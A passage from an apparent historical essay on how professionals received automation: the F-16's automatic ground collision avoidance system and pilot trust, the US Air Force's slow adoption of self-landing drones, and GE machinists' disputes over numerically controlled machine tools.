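The participants were also giving their opinion of a research prototype that no employer was proposing to use to cut staff. The stakes were more realistic in the STARS dispute, because controllers expected to use the equipment every day, but it too concerned better displays, not replacing anyone. In NASA's simulation, sectors had twice as many aircraft at the highest level of automation as at the lowest. An employer could use a gain like that to handle more flights or to employ fewer controllers. Controllers who accept nearly every suggestion in a simulator might still vote against the tool if they expected it to lead to job cuts.

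## Fighter pilots and automatic ground collision avoidance

In September 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, without waiting for the pilot's approval. The Air Force was asking its pilots to accept a more intrusive system than the one in the air traffic control experiments, where controllers could reject the machine's advice.

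The system is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, known as controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to such accidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives the same share of deaths but a higher share of F-16 losses, roughly half.

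### How the system works

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system works. The computer uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain. It predicts the flight path, works out the profile of the ground ahead and compares the two. If it predicts a collision, it waits until almost the last moment at which the aircraft could still escape. Then it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. It rolls first because pulling back on the stick in an upside-down aircraft would steer it towards the ground. Once the danger has passed, it hands the controls back.

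An alert pilot who saw the danger could do the same, but a pilot in cloud can lose track of which way is up. This happened to an F-22 pilot in Alaska in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Hard turns can also drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out. Popular Science described two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. The software took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other.

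Those heights are large because a fast jet needs a lot of room to pull out of a steep dive. If an aircraft dives at speed *v* and angle *γ*, then pulls up at *n* times the force of gravity *g*, it loses roughly *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / *g*(*n* − 1) in height before it levels out. At 250 metres per second (about 560 mph) and 5 g, that is about 80 feet in a 10-degree dive and 2,600 feet in a 60-degree dive. A system that triggered at a fixed height would therefore intervene much too early for a pilot flying low through a valley or much too late for one diving steeply.

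### Why it took thirty years

Engineers began work on the system in 1984, using a research F-16. The first version relied on a radar altimeter and worked in only some kinds of flight. Versions with a digital map followed in the early 1990s, and in 1998 the team tested one that covered the aircraft's full range of flight. The Air Force took another 16 years to put the system into service.

Distrust was one reason. Test pilots told Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, that some people in the Air Force believed "CFIT [controlled flight into terrain] weeds out the weak". On this view, good pilots don't crash, so they don't need a machine to rescue them. The test pilots thought that older pilots, some of whom now made the decisions, might be the slowest to trust the system. Even pilots who favoured it tended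 to say that it would help their colleagues, without mentioning their own safety. There was also gossip that the system didn't work, although no aircraft that had crashed was carrying it.

Good pilots crash too, contrary to the belief that only weak ones do. In 2001 Major Aaron George, a pilot in the squadron that tested Auto-GCAS, flew into the ground in a jet that didn't have the system. He and a photographer died. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the squadron's later commander said the system could have saved them.

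Inadequate data storage and a lack of funding also held the system back. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, data storage in the 1980s was not good enough for operational aircraft, and the prospect of saving money finally convinced the Pentagon. Combat equipment often got funding ahead of safety equipment. In 1996 the project's Air Force funding ran out, so the team looked for a foreign partner and found Sweden.

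In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005 and 2006 found that ground collisions were as frequent as before, despite many new warning systems, and that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. According to Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units, the study's author estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. By autumn 2010 testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure.

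Supporters also began describing the system as an improvement in combat as well as in safety. Test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did.

### Why avoiding a collision came third

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three principles that guided the design, in order of priority:

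1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the last of the system's priorities because fighter pilots sometimes fly close to the ground on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. A recovery that starts too early takes control from a pilot who was flying properly, whereas an early warning is only a distraction. Test pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided these nuisance activations.

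Pilots can also switch Auto-GCAS off, which removes its protection. Suppose, hypothetically, that one design would prevent 98% of ground collisions when on, but interferes so often that pilots switch it off on 30% of flights. It would prevent about 69% of collisions overall. A more cautious design that would prevent only 90% when on, but that pilots switched off on just 5% of flights, would prevent about 86%, assuming the danger is the same whether the system is on or off. Ranking collision avoidance last could therefore still result in fewer collisions.

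### The 1.5-second budget

Earlier designers had used the aircraft's height to judge whether a recovery came too early. In 1997 flight tests, the team measured time instead. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

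Niedober and colleagues report that pilots would accept a recovery only if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. These conditions are connected, because a gentler recovery has to start sooner. By the formula above, pulling up at 3 g takes twice as much height as at 5 g.

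The engineers called the 1.5 seconds a "nuisance budget". They had to fit all the system's errors into it, including those in the map, the sensors and the prediction of the aircraft's path. As a simplified example, suppose the computer starts a recovery when it estimates that *b* seconds are left, and the estimate can be wrong by up to *E* seconds in either direction. The aircraft is sure to clear the ground only if *b* ≥ *E*, and the recovery is sure not to annoy the pilot only if *b* + *E* ≤ 1.5. Both conditions can be met only if *E* is 0.75 seconds or less.

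If the error is at most half a second, any trigger between 0.5 and 1 second is both safe and acceptable to the pilot, but if the error can reach a full second, no trigger is both. In that case, a 1-second trigger would always save the aircraft but would sometimes start the recovery 2 seconds early. A 0.5-second trigger would never annoy the pilot but could start it half a second too late. The order of priorities favours the 0.5-second trigger, so the engineers would have to accept some crashes or get a more accurate map.

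The time budget was another reason not to rely on warnings. Earlier research had shown that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A warning would therefore have to come at least 2 seconds before the last possible moment, half a second earlier than pilots would accept. Niedober and colleagues concluded that nobody could design a warning system free of nuisance alerts, so the machine had to fly the recovery itself, which made the system less annoying even though it took more control away from the pilot.

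This argument has a gap, because the tests measured when pilots would accept an automatic pull-up, and they might tolerate a warning light or voice somewhat earlier. But nuisance warnings had led pilots to turn off existing warning systems, and no warning can help an unconscious pilot.

### What pilots said about it

Koltai and colleagues used questionnaires, interviews and observation of test flights to study 15 experimental test pilots who had all flown with Auto-GCAS. When asked how much automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS, on a scale from 1 to 10, 64% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Those with the least experience of the system gave the lowest ratings.

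Eleven of the pilots also marked on a graph how their trust compared with what they thought the system could do. They generally trusted it too little at first and ended only slightly below the right level. Pilots described this remaining scepticism as part of their training. But they had helped to develop and test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive.

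The test pilots disagreed about whether the display should show two arrows, called chevrons, by default. The chevrons move towards each other on the transparent screen in front of the pilot as a recovery approaches, and they meet when the computer takes over. They give the pilot a chance to pull up first, but they also show exactly how close the aircraft can get to the ground, so a pilot could use them to fly lower. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one admitted that he had felt more comfortable flying lower with it.

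After the system entered service, Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots online for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016). The pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation in which they used it all predicted their trust. A separate analysis, also based on 142 F-16 pilots, found that those who considered the system more useful were much more likely to report using it. Ease of use was only moderately related to how useful they considered it. Neither result shows what caused what, since pilots may come to value the system because they leave it on.

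About 12% of the surveyed pilots, or roughly 17 people, had experienced an activation. Most were judging a system that had never taken over from them. Air Combat Command had confirmed four saves by May 2016, so at least 13 of those 17 pilots had experienced activations that did not count as saves. Some of these activations may have been nuisances, and in others the pilot might have recovered in time anyway.

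*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots. The pilots generally liked the system. They trusted it because it had saved lives, and they blamed the hardware when it malfunctioned. To the researchers' surprise, pilots said that an activation did not damage anyone's reputation, which is encouraging in a service where some had thought that crashes weeded out the weak. The interviews also suggested that the arrows could change how pilots flew, so the test pilots' worry about them had some basis.

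### The aircraft and pilots saved

*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) recounts the first save credited to Auto-GCAS, which involved an F-16 over Syria. The news came out in February 2015, five months after the system entered service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two other F-16 pilots had died after becoming disoriented in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing the system.

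The Air Force Research Laboratory later put the total saved at 10 F-16s and 11 pilots, the most recent in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy*, so one of the jets must have had two people aboard. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s.

The laboratory helped to develop the system and Lockheed Martin sells it, so both have an interest in a high number of saves. Still, a save is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. It is harder to know whether the system also encourages risky flying, because rescuing a pilot who flew too low while relying on Auto-GCAS also counts as a save. Accident rates before and after 2014 would be better evidence. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that carry it.

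Other forces now want Auto GCAS. The US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Israel has bought it. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that after a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the head of the US Air Force to ask for faster delivery.

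### Why pilots had little to lose

Auto-GCAS rarely intervenes. More than 600 American F-16s carry it, according to Defence Blog, and Lockheed Martin's count works out to about one save a year. Pilots still fly the aircraft by hand and get plenty of practice, so Bainbridge's concern about fading skills hardly applies. They also already know the recovery manoeuvre from their training.

The system also does not threaten anyone's job. It acts for a few seconds, and then a pilot must take back control, so an air force cannot use it to employ fewer pilots, as airlines cut their crews by removing the flight engineer. Because the system can save the pilot's own life, a pilot who distrusts it has a strong personal reason to find out whether it works, whereas a controller who accepts a tool's advice may be helping an employer more than themselves.

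The remaining objection was interference, which engineers could measure and design around. This makes Auto-GCAS an unusually easy case. The Air Force was slower to accept self-landing drones, which took over a routine part of the pilot's job.

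## The US Air Force and drones that land themselves

The US Army and the US Air Force both flew drones in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they landed them differently. The Army trained enlisted soldiers, who rank below officers, to operate its drones and let software land them. The Air Force assigned its Predator drones to officers who had learned to fly in ordinary aircraft, and they landed the drones by hand while watching video from the onboard camera. The Air Force did not land the Predator's larger successor, the Reaper, automatically until 2018, four years after its F-16s began carrying software that could take the controls from the pilot.

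### Landing over a video link

For most of a mission, a Predator's crew controlled it by satellite from a base in the United States. Suppose the picture takes one second to reach the pilot and the pilot's command takes another second to reach the aircraft. At 40 metres per second (about 90 mph), the drone has travelled 80 metres by the time it responds to what the pilot saw. A pilot who sees the nose drop pulls back on the stick, sees nothing happen and pulls back harder, and then both commands take effect. This overcorrection can wreck the aircraft just above a runway, though it may not matter at 15,000 feet.

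Creech Air Force Base's *SLR* gives this delay as the reason crews use a direct radio link for manual takeoffs and landings. The link has a short range, so the Air Force stationed separate landing crews near the runways overseas. These crews handed the drone to a crew in the United States after takeoff and took it back before landing. Even without the delay, the landing crews could not feel the aircraft move and saw only what the camera showed.

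The handover to a landing crew also added risk. In November 2015, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, a Reaper with a failed generator diverted to a different landing crew, which tried to take control without calibrating its station for a Reaper. The drone went into reverse thrust, stalled and crashed.

The two services also disagreed about whether operating a drone counted as flying. In *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual*, an Army sergeant who had operated drones in Iraq told the British technology site The Register that experience in crewed aircraft was irrelevant to the work, and complained of constantly having to battle an "Oh, you fly an X-box" attitude. In Abbott's terms, this was a contest over jurisdiction. Automatic landing strengthened the Army's case, because it is harder to argue that only a trained pilot should be in charge if software can do the hardest part of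 the flight.

### The accusation of 2009

On 27 April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of procurement, criticized the Air Force in his last meeting with reporters. According to Stars and Stripes' *Official*, he complained that the service had lost a third of its Predators and still had not budgeted for automatic landing. He blamed a significant share of the losses on the ground control stations and the pilots, and contrasted the Air Force with the Army, whose drones could land themselves. He said he had ordered the Air Force to adopt automatic landing as fast as possible and, according to the news site DoDBuzz's *Young Slams AF Over UAVs* (2009), that it was resisting.

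Young's spokesman, Chris Isleib, then corrected the figures. Since 1994 the Air Force had bought 195 Predators and lost 65 in Class A mishaps, the military's most serious category of accident. He attributed 36% of those mishaps, or about 23, to human error, which often stemmed from problems with the ground station. He also said that about 15% "of the total" had been destroyed during landing, but did not make clear whether the total was aircraft lost or aircraft bought.

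A defence official told Stars and Stripes that roughly half of the human-error accidents had happened during landing. Defense Daily quoted Young as saying that automatic landing could have prevented "probably a sixth" of the losses.

| Basis of the estimate | Number of Predators |
|---|---|
| 15% of the 65 lost | about 10 |
| 15% of the 195 bought | about 29 |
| Half of the losses from human error | about 12 |
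| A sixth of the 65 lost | about 11 |

The smaller reading is almost certainly right, and Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) interprets the figure the same way. By Young's estimate, then, five out of six lost Predators would have crashed anyway. Isleib predicted a larger improvement, a 25% cut in the mishap rate, but that prediction also assumed better ground stations.

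Young put the price of a Predator at $3 million to $4 million, so 10 to 12 landing losses had cost between $30 million and $48 million over 15 years. Nobody had yet estimated the cost of fitting automatic landing. If the Air Force had fitted it to 130 remaining aircraft and avoided the same losses again, it would have broken even at roughly $230,000 to $370,000 per aircraft. This estimate is crude because it ignores the increase in flying by 2009, which made more landing accidents likely, and the patrols that commanders lose when a Predator crashes. But it suggests that the price of the equipment mattered, and Young's complaint left it out.

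### The Air Force's reply

That same week, Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, defended the service. The Pentagon had told the Air Force to send as many surveillance aircraft to the wars as possible. The Air Force was keeping 35 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air at once and expected to reach 50 by 2011, two years before the Army's version of the Predator would be ready for combat.

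The magazine also argued that no automatic landing system existed for the Predator, and that the one used on the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, was too heavy. This is plausible because the Global Hawk could carry about 2,000 pounds of equipment and the Predator about 500. The Global Hawk also shows that the Air Force was willing to buy a drone that landed itself.

Still, the lack of a system is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because the Army was getting one for its own version of the Predator from the same manufacturer. Young complained that the Air Force had not budgeted for one. The magazine did say that the Air Force might adopt the Army's system once it was mature. Defense Daily's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* reports that an Air Force officer also promised automatic landing eventually.

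The magazine also said that landing crews near the runway had already reduced accidents by avoiding the satellite delay, but it gave no figures. If it was right, some of Young's 65 losses came from a landing method the Air Force had since given up, and automatic landing would have prevented fewer crashes from 2009 onwards than his estimate implied.

### Why the Army's record proves little

Young said the Army had lost only "an insignificant fraction" of its drones. But in the email that corrected Young's figures, Isleib admitted that he had no similar crash data for the Shadow, the Army's main self-landing drone at the time. The Army's version of the Predator, called the Sky Warrior and later the Gray Eagle, would have been a fairer comparison, but it had not yet entered combat.

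The Shadow is smaller than the Predator, and Army operators worked close to the troops they supported, so they did not have to fly by satellite from another continent. Software was one of several differences that could have affected the number of crashes.

Counting losses as a share of aircraft bought also makes a heavily used fleet look unsafe. Montgomery, an Air Force commander, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was unfair to the Predator. He said a wing of 72 F-16s might fly 15,000 hours a year in combat, while his Predators were flying about ten times as much. The Predator then had about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 hours, so 150,000 hours a year would bring about ten accidents. That is alarming in a small fleet, even though the risk in any one hour is low.

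Software didn't eliminate human error in the Army either. The Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow mishaps between fiscal years 2019 and 2021 to human error, slightly more than the 36% that Isleib gave for the Predator. Human error's share can rise simply because machines fail less often. However, the rate of the Shadow's less serious accidents also nearly doubled between 2017 and 2021, while its annual flying fell from about 77,000 hours to 31,000. Operators who fly less get less practice, which would fit Bainbridge's argument, but the aircraft were also getting older.

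### From the first tests to routine use

From 2012, the Air Force could no longer cite technical limits as a reason not to land the Reaper automatically. Rees (2012) reported in *Predator B Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability* that the manufacturer, General Atomics, had landed a Reaper automatically 106 times, using a system adapted from the Army's Gray Eagle, which had completed more than 10,000 automatic takeoffs and landings. The company called all 106 landings "textbook". These were the seller's own tests, and trials in stronger winds and at full weight had only just begun, but they showed that the system could work on the Air Force's aircraft.

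The Air Force waited another three years to approve automatic takeoff and landing. In July 2015 Deborah James, the Secretary of the Air Force, announced that Predators and Reapers could use it. According to Aviation Week's *USAF Embraces U.S. Army Model Of Automated UAV Takeoff, Landing*, she was under pressure because the Air Force was having trouble training and keeping drone pilots.

Two military officers, Robert Kinney and David Rayman, described those problems in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. The number of drone patrols grew by 800% between 2007 and 2015. Pilots worked long hours at remote bases, had poor chances of promotion and felt that the rest of the service valued them less, and many left. The Air Force responded in 2015 with bonuses, more staff and a temporary cut from 65 patrols to 60. Automatic landing could help by reducing the number of landing crews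 and the time spent training them.

The Air Force still moved slowly. *US Air Force Reaper UAS Performs First Automated Landing* (Ball, 2018) reported the first automatic landing of an Air Force Reaper and a plan to introduce the system in autumn 2019. Operational crews did not test it until February 2021 (Rio Rosado, 2021, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*). Air Combat Command announced that a crew at one Nevada base used a satellite link that July to fly a Reaper from another base, with no landing crew on site. An attack squadron first used the system on a routine training flight in August.

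By 2023 the Air Force was teaching new pilots to take off and land MQ-9 Reapers via satellite. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* described an exercise in North Dakota that used ten maintainers, compared with about 55 for earlier Reaper operations. Commanders valued this because they could send drones to small airfields at short notice. Human crews still had to oversee each landing.

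That turns landing into a monitoring job. The pilot starts a planned sequence and watches it, and no longer has a colleague beside the runway who could land the drone by hand without the satellite delay. Bainbridge would call the crew a nominal backup, since if the software fails during an approach, they may have to attempt the kind of landing the Air Force stopped using because it caused accidents.

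We can't tell from the accident figures whether automatic landing made drones safer. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reported only four Class A mishaps in 292,000 hours of Reaper flying in fiscal year 2017, or about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. The Air Force achieved that rate before its first automatic landing, as crews gained experience. Even if all four accidents happened during landing, the system could have prevented at most four serious accidents that year.

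In fiscal year 2023, with the system in use, the accident rate for all Air Force drones was 2.91 per 100,000 hours, the highest since 2016, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). That rate includes accidents from every cause, so it isn't evidence against automatic landing either. Judging Young's prediction would require figures for landing accidents alone.

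### How far professional identity explains the delay

In *Air Force UAVs*, a history of the service's drones up to 2000, Ehrhard (2010) looked for cases of pilots obstructing drones and found "none of any consequence". He calls it a legend that pilots resisted drones to protect their jobs and way of life, a popular explanation known as the "white scarf syndrome". He argues that Air Force leaders were too enthusiastic in the early 1970s, paying for drones long before the technology was ready. Ehrhard was a special assistant to the Air Force's chief of staff when the study appeared, so he was hardly neutral, but he drew on declassified documents and interviews.

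Ehrhard's account of the Predator also gives practical reasons for using pilots. Allan Rutherford, the Navy captain who ran the original project, was not an aviator, but he insisted on qualified military pilots because they would be flying a large aircraft through crowded foreign airspace. When the Air Force took over the Predator in 1996, it received what Ehrhard calls an undeveloped prototype, with poor reliability and inadequate manuals. The commander of the first Air Force Predator squadron recalled that they had to "start from scratch" and create even their own parts bins and test flight plans. The Air Force had more urgent things to buy than an automatic landing system.

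But Ehrhard's account ends nine years before Young's complaint, and it mostly covers whether the Air Force wanted drones, not who should fly them. His evidence on who should fly them suggests that identity mattered. General Ronald Fogleman, the chief of staff who fought to get the Predator, thought it best that "airmen operated the system" and expected the Army to ruin it. He sent experienced pilots so that nobody could blame the pilots if the Predator failed. The Air Force could want drones and still think of them as aircraft that needed its kind of pilot.

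Kinney and Rayman put much more weight on culture. They repeat an account of Air Force officers laughing and snorting through an early briefing on the Predator, and find it telling that the service sent no pilots on the drone's first combat deployment in 1995, though Ehrhard says it sent one. Matwick, who flew both F-16s and drones, takes a similar view in *AF RPA Training* (2017). He argues that the Air Force made its drone training harder to adapt to automation by modelling it on its other pilot training. The Army by then flew a similar aircraft in the same airspace, so he concludes that culture was the main remaining difference between the two programmes.

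Jacquelyn Schneider, co-author of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a recent book on American unmanned weapons, told a Hoover Institution audience that a military service's identity is the main reason it buys some technologies over others. In a 2026 CIA review with the same title, Robert Coventry objected that the book neglects the CIA's part in developing the Predator and so does not test its thesis on the most promising case.

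Weight, an unfinished aircraft and wartime demand can explain most of the delay up to about 2012, but much less of the six years between the manufacturer's tests and the Air Force's first automatic landing. Demand for patrols was still high, and testing would have left fewer aircraft and crews to fly them, but the same demand was wearing out the pilots whom automatic landing could have relieved. Professional identity probably made the system seem less urgent until the pilot shortage became severe, although no document or testimony shows that anyone delayed it for that reason.

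The clearest sign that status mattered came after the 2015 decision. Congress ordered the Air Force to train enlisted drone pilots, as the Army did. According to Kinney and Rayman, the Air Force at first assigned them only to the unarmed Global Hawk, which flies by computer and whose units already had more officer pilots than they needed. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, the Air Force's former intelligence chief, had argued that the real shortage was of instructors, so more recruits would not help. A shortage of instructors is a reason not to train enlisted pilots for the Reaper, but it doesn't explain why the Air Force sent them to units that already had too many pilots.

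## Machinists and mill operators in automated factories

The US Air Force was slow to let software land its drones, but in the 1950s it paid to automate the work of the machinists who made parts for its aircraft. Machinists cut metal on machine tools such as lathes and milling machines. They moved the cutter with cranks and levers while watching, listening and feeling for signs that the cut was going wrong. Once the machine could move its own cutter, watching the machine became a much larger part of the job. Pulp mill operators went through a similar change a generation later, when their employers moved them from the machinery to computer screens.

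### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine that makes the same part a million times is fairly easy to automate. Machine tools were harder because a typical shop made small batches of different parts, and somebody had to give the machine new instructions for each batch.

In 1947, General Electric (GE) demonstrated one solution, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. When the tape was played back, the machine repeated them and made an identical part.

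The alternative was numerical control. A programmer described the part mathematically from the drawing, worked out the cutter's path and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold this idea to the Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a working machine three years later.

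In *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), the historian David Noble compares the two methods to two ways of making a roll for a player piano. Someone could work from the score and mark every note on a paper grid, or a pianist could play the piece while a device recorded the keys. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at GE, saw the record-playback lathe and put it in his novel *Player Piano*.

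A programmer has to foresee everything. If he forgets the clamp that holds the part, the cutter may hit it. A machinist making the first part can see the clamp, but record-playback could capture only what a skilled person could do by hand or by tracing a pattern.

GE's engineers expected a few excellent machinists to make the record-playback tapes and less skilled people to load the machines, so they did not design the system to protect machinists. Still, those few would have kept the programming. In Abbott's terms, they could have claimed jurisdiction more easily over programming done by making a part than over programming done by writing code. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's trade union federation, found some support for this in 1968. The machinists on six British record-playback machines had kept both their control of the work and the pay scale for conventional machines.

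### Why numerical control won

GE sold only one record-playback system, for milling aircraft skins, and the machine soon ran on a form of numerical control instead. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) argued that managers chose numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor.

Machinists who controlled the speed of their machines could limit how much they produced, a practice managers called "pacing". They did this because, if they worked too fast, the company might cut the rate it paid per piece or run out of work and lay people off. Managers had wanted to stop pacing for decades, and GE had just lost the biggest strike in its history, in which machinists played a leading part.

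Noble's best evidence comes from engineers who worked on both record-playback and numerical control. Earl Troup recalled that with record-playback the machinist would still have set the speeds, the number of cuts and the output, and that numerical control gave those decisions to management. He saw nothing wrong with that. One visitor to a record-playback demonstration asked for a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". John Dutcher recalled that Bethlehem Steel had asked GE for an automatic grinding machine because its operators would finish only so many steel rolls a day, whatever managers wanted.

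These recollections show that some managers openly wanted control. But the engineers spoke to Noble about thirty years later, and some were explaining why their own product had failed. The visitor's remark was also partly a technical complaint, since a machine that only copies people is limited to what people can do.

The technical case was strong for aircraft. The Air Force wanted complex parts cut from difficult materials by machines that controlled four or five directions of movement at once, and Noble accepts that neither record-playback nor manual methods could do this. Accuracy is a weaker explanation. GE's record-playback system could reproduce movements to within a thousandth of an inch, as good as any pattern-following machine then on sale, though it picked up small errors in both recording and playback. Harry Ankeney, who worked for a machine-tool builder, remembered a "mania for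 accuracy" in which customers rejected anything that started with a known loss of accuracy, even though they were asking for far more precision than the best machines could deliver.

The military also spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. In 1955 the Air Force rewrote the specifications for its machine tool stockpile to require numerical control, and it agreed to pay for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories. At the time, the only complete one was in a laboratory at MIT. With the military paying, manufacturers no longer had much reason to work on anything else or to keep the price down for small shops.

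Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects to build automatic controllers for machine tools in the mid-1950s. The expected market did not appear, and the firms abandoned all of their early projects. This fits Noble's claim that the Air Force created the American market, though British firms may have had other problems too.

The complex parts and the subsidy are enough to explain the choice in aircraft factories. The desire for control matters more in explaining why nobody developed record-playback for ordinary shops. Noble estimates that skilled machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking jobs, so the potential market was large. But practical problems also got in the way. GE sold its controls to machine-tool builders, not to the shops that used the machines, and Harry Palmer, a manager on the project, thought the shops would have wanted record-playback but never heard of it. The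 engineers also ran out of money before they had fixed the system's faults.

Noble says he emphasized control because other accounts usually leave it out. That is a good reason to write about control, but it doesn't show how much control mattered compared with other factors. The desire for control probably explains why managers were so enthusiastic about numerical control better than it explains why record-playback failed.

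### What the machines still needed

Many managers expected unskilled people to load the new machines and press start. But cutters wear down, rough castings vary in size, and metal clamped flat can spring back into a curve when released. New programs also contained mistakes. Someone had to notice these problems and adjust the machine before it ruined an expensive part or damaged itself. Companies that had put unskilled people on the machines soon changed their minds, so the deskilling managers had hoped for mostly didn't happen.

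Operators also found that they could still control the pace. The machines had a dial for overriding the programmed speed, which operators needed to get a good cut. In some shops they left it at 70% or 80% all day. Some managers responded by writing programs that ran at 130% of the intended speed. With the dial at 70%, such a program runs at 91% of the intended speed. Other managers locked the dials, and then had trouble producing usable parts.

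### The pay dispute at Lynn

At its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, GE put operators of numerically controlled lathes in pay grade R-17 and operators of conventional lathes in the higher grade R-19, even though both groups often made the same parts. GE argued that the tape had replaced the operator's judgement. The operators replied that they had to watch more closely than before, because they had to anticipate the machine's errors as well as their own.

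In December 1963 the operators filed a group complaint. GE rejected it at every stage and refused arbitration. In October 1964 the operators discovered that managers were quietly paying two of them at the higher grade, a common way of persuading individuals to produce more. They walked out, and about 600 people eventually joined the strike, which lasted a week. Their union argued that, by making these payments, GE had in effect admitted that the job was worth the higher grade.

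GE then offered the higher grade in exchange for new rules on layoffs and transfers that would have made it harder for long-serving employees to move into these jobs. The union refused, and in January 1965 the whole plant went on strike for 28 days. GE agreed to pay R-19 whether or not the union's members accepted the new rules, and the members voted the rules down.

The operators were right that the machines needed skilled people, as GE's later trouble with scrapped parts confirmed. But being right doesn't fully explain why they won. When the union's researcher compared pay on similar machines elsewhere, he found that some companies had kept the old rate and others had cut it, apparently depending on how strong the local union was and how well it negotiated.

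The higher grade did not end the trouble. GE judged the operators by "tape time", the share of time a machine spent running its program, and wanted 80%. Operators lost tape time if they stopped the program to correct a cut, but not if they let the machine ruin the part. They also learned to inflate their tape time by running a slow roughing program on a finishing job, which could stretch 20 minutes of work to an hour and a half. Some stopped showing any initiative, reasoning that if they were treated as button-pushers, they should only push buttons. The area with the most advanced equipment became the plant's bottleneck.

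### The Pilot Program

In 1968 GE tried giving the operators more responsibility. Its managers had concluded that the operators were unmotivated because of how the company organized their jobs. Under the Pilot Program, 21 volunteers ran seven lathes over three shifts without a foreman. They got a 10% bonus, flexible lunch breaks and some paid overtime so that one shift could talk to the next. Their duties grew to include finding faults in programs, making small repairs and inspecting parts.

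The union was wary of the program. GE was abolishing piecework in the same plant, which would reduce the earnings of some of the union's best-paid members, and the union suspected that the program was a sweetener for that change. It also worried that GE would learn what the operators knew and then use it against them. GE never gave the union the figures it had asked for on scrap and downtime before the experiment began, saying they weren't available.

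GE also held back on training, teaching the basics of numerical control in the first year but not how to write or edit programs. Foremen feared for their jobs, and some engineers and planners resented operators who took over parts of their work. The operators complained that managers still weren't letting them run the area.

In June 1970 GE went further by letting the operators take over scheduling and most of the paperwork, and refuse badly made parts from the previous stage of production. The operators declined to take responsibility for discipline. Noble reports that output and machine use soon rose, and that losses fell. In 1971 GE extended the program to about 60 people, with a 16% bonus for those who had been in it from the start.

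R. D. Grimes, a General Motors executive, visited GE in 1972 and was impressed. He reported less scrap, fewer defects and no grievances, and recommended that his company try something similar. He also saw that GE couldn't prove it had saved money, because it had no firm baseline and had changed many of its products. Absenteeism was rising, and he thought some operators were abusing their freedom.

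That summer GE told the union that the program had produced no significant improvement in labour costs, machine use or quality. GE still measured machine use by tape time. The union objected that this ignored the introduction of new parts, inadequate support, poor scheduling and the extra work of setting up for short runs, but it had collected no figures of its own.

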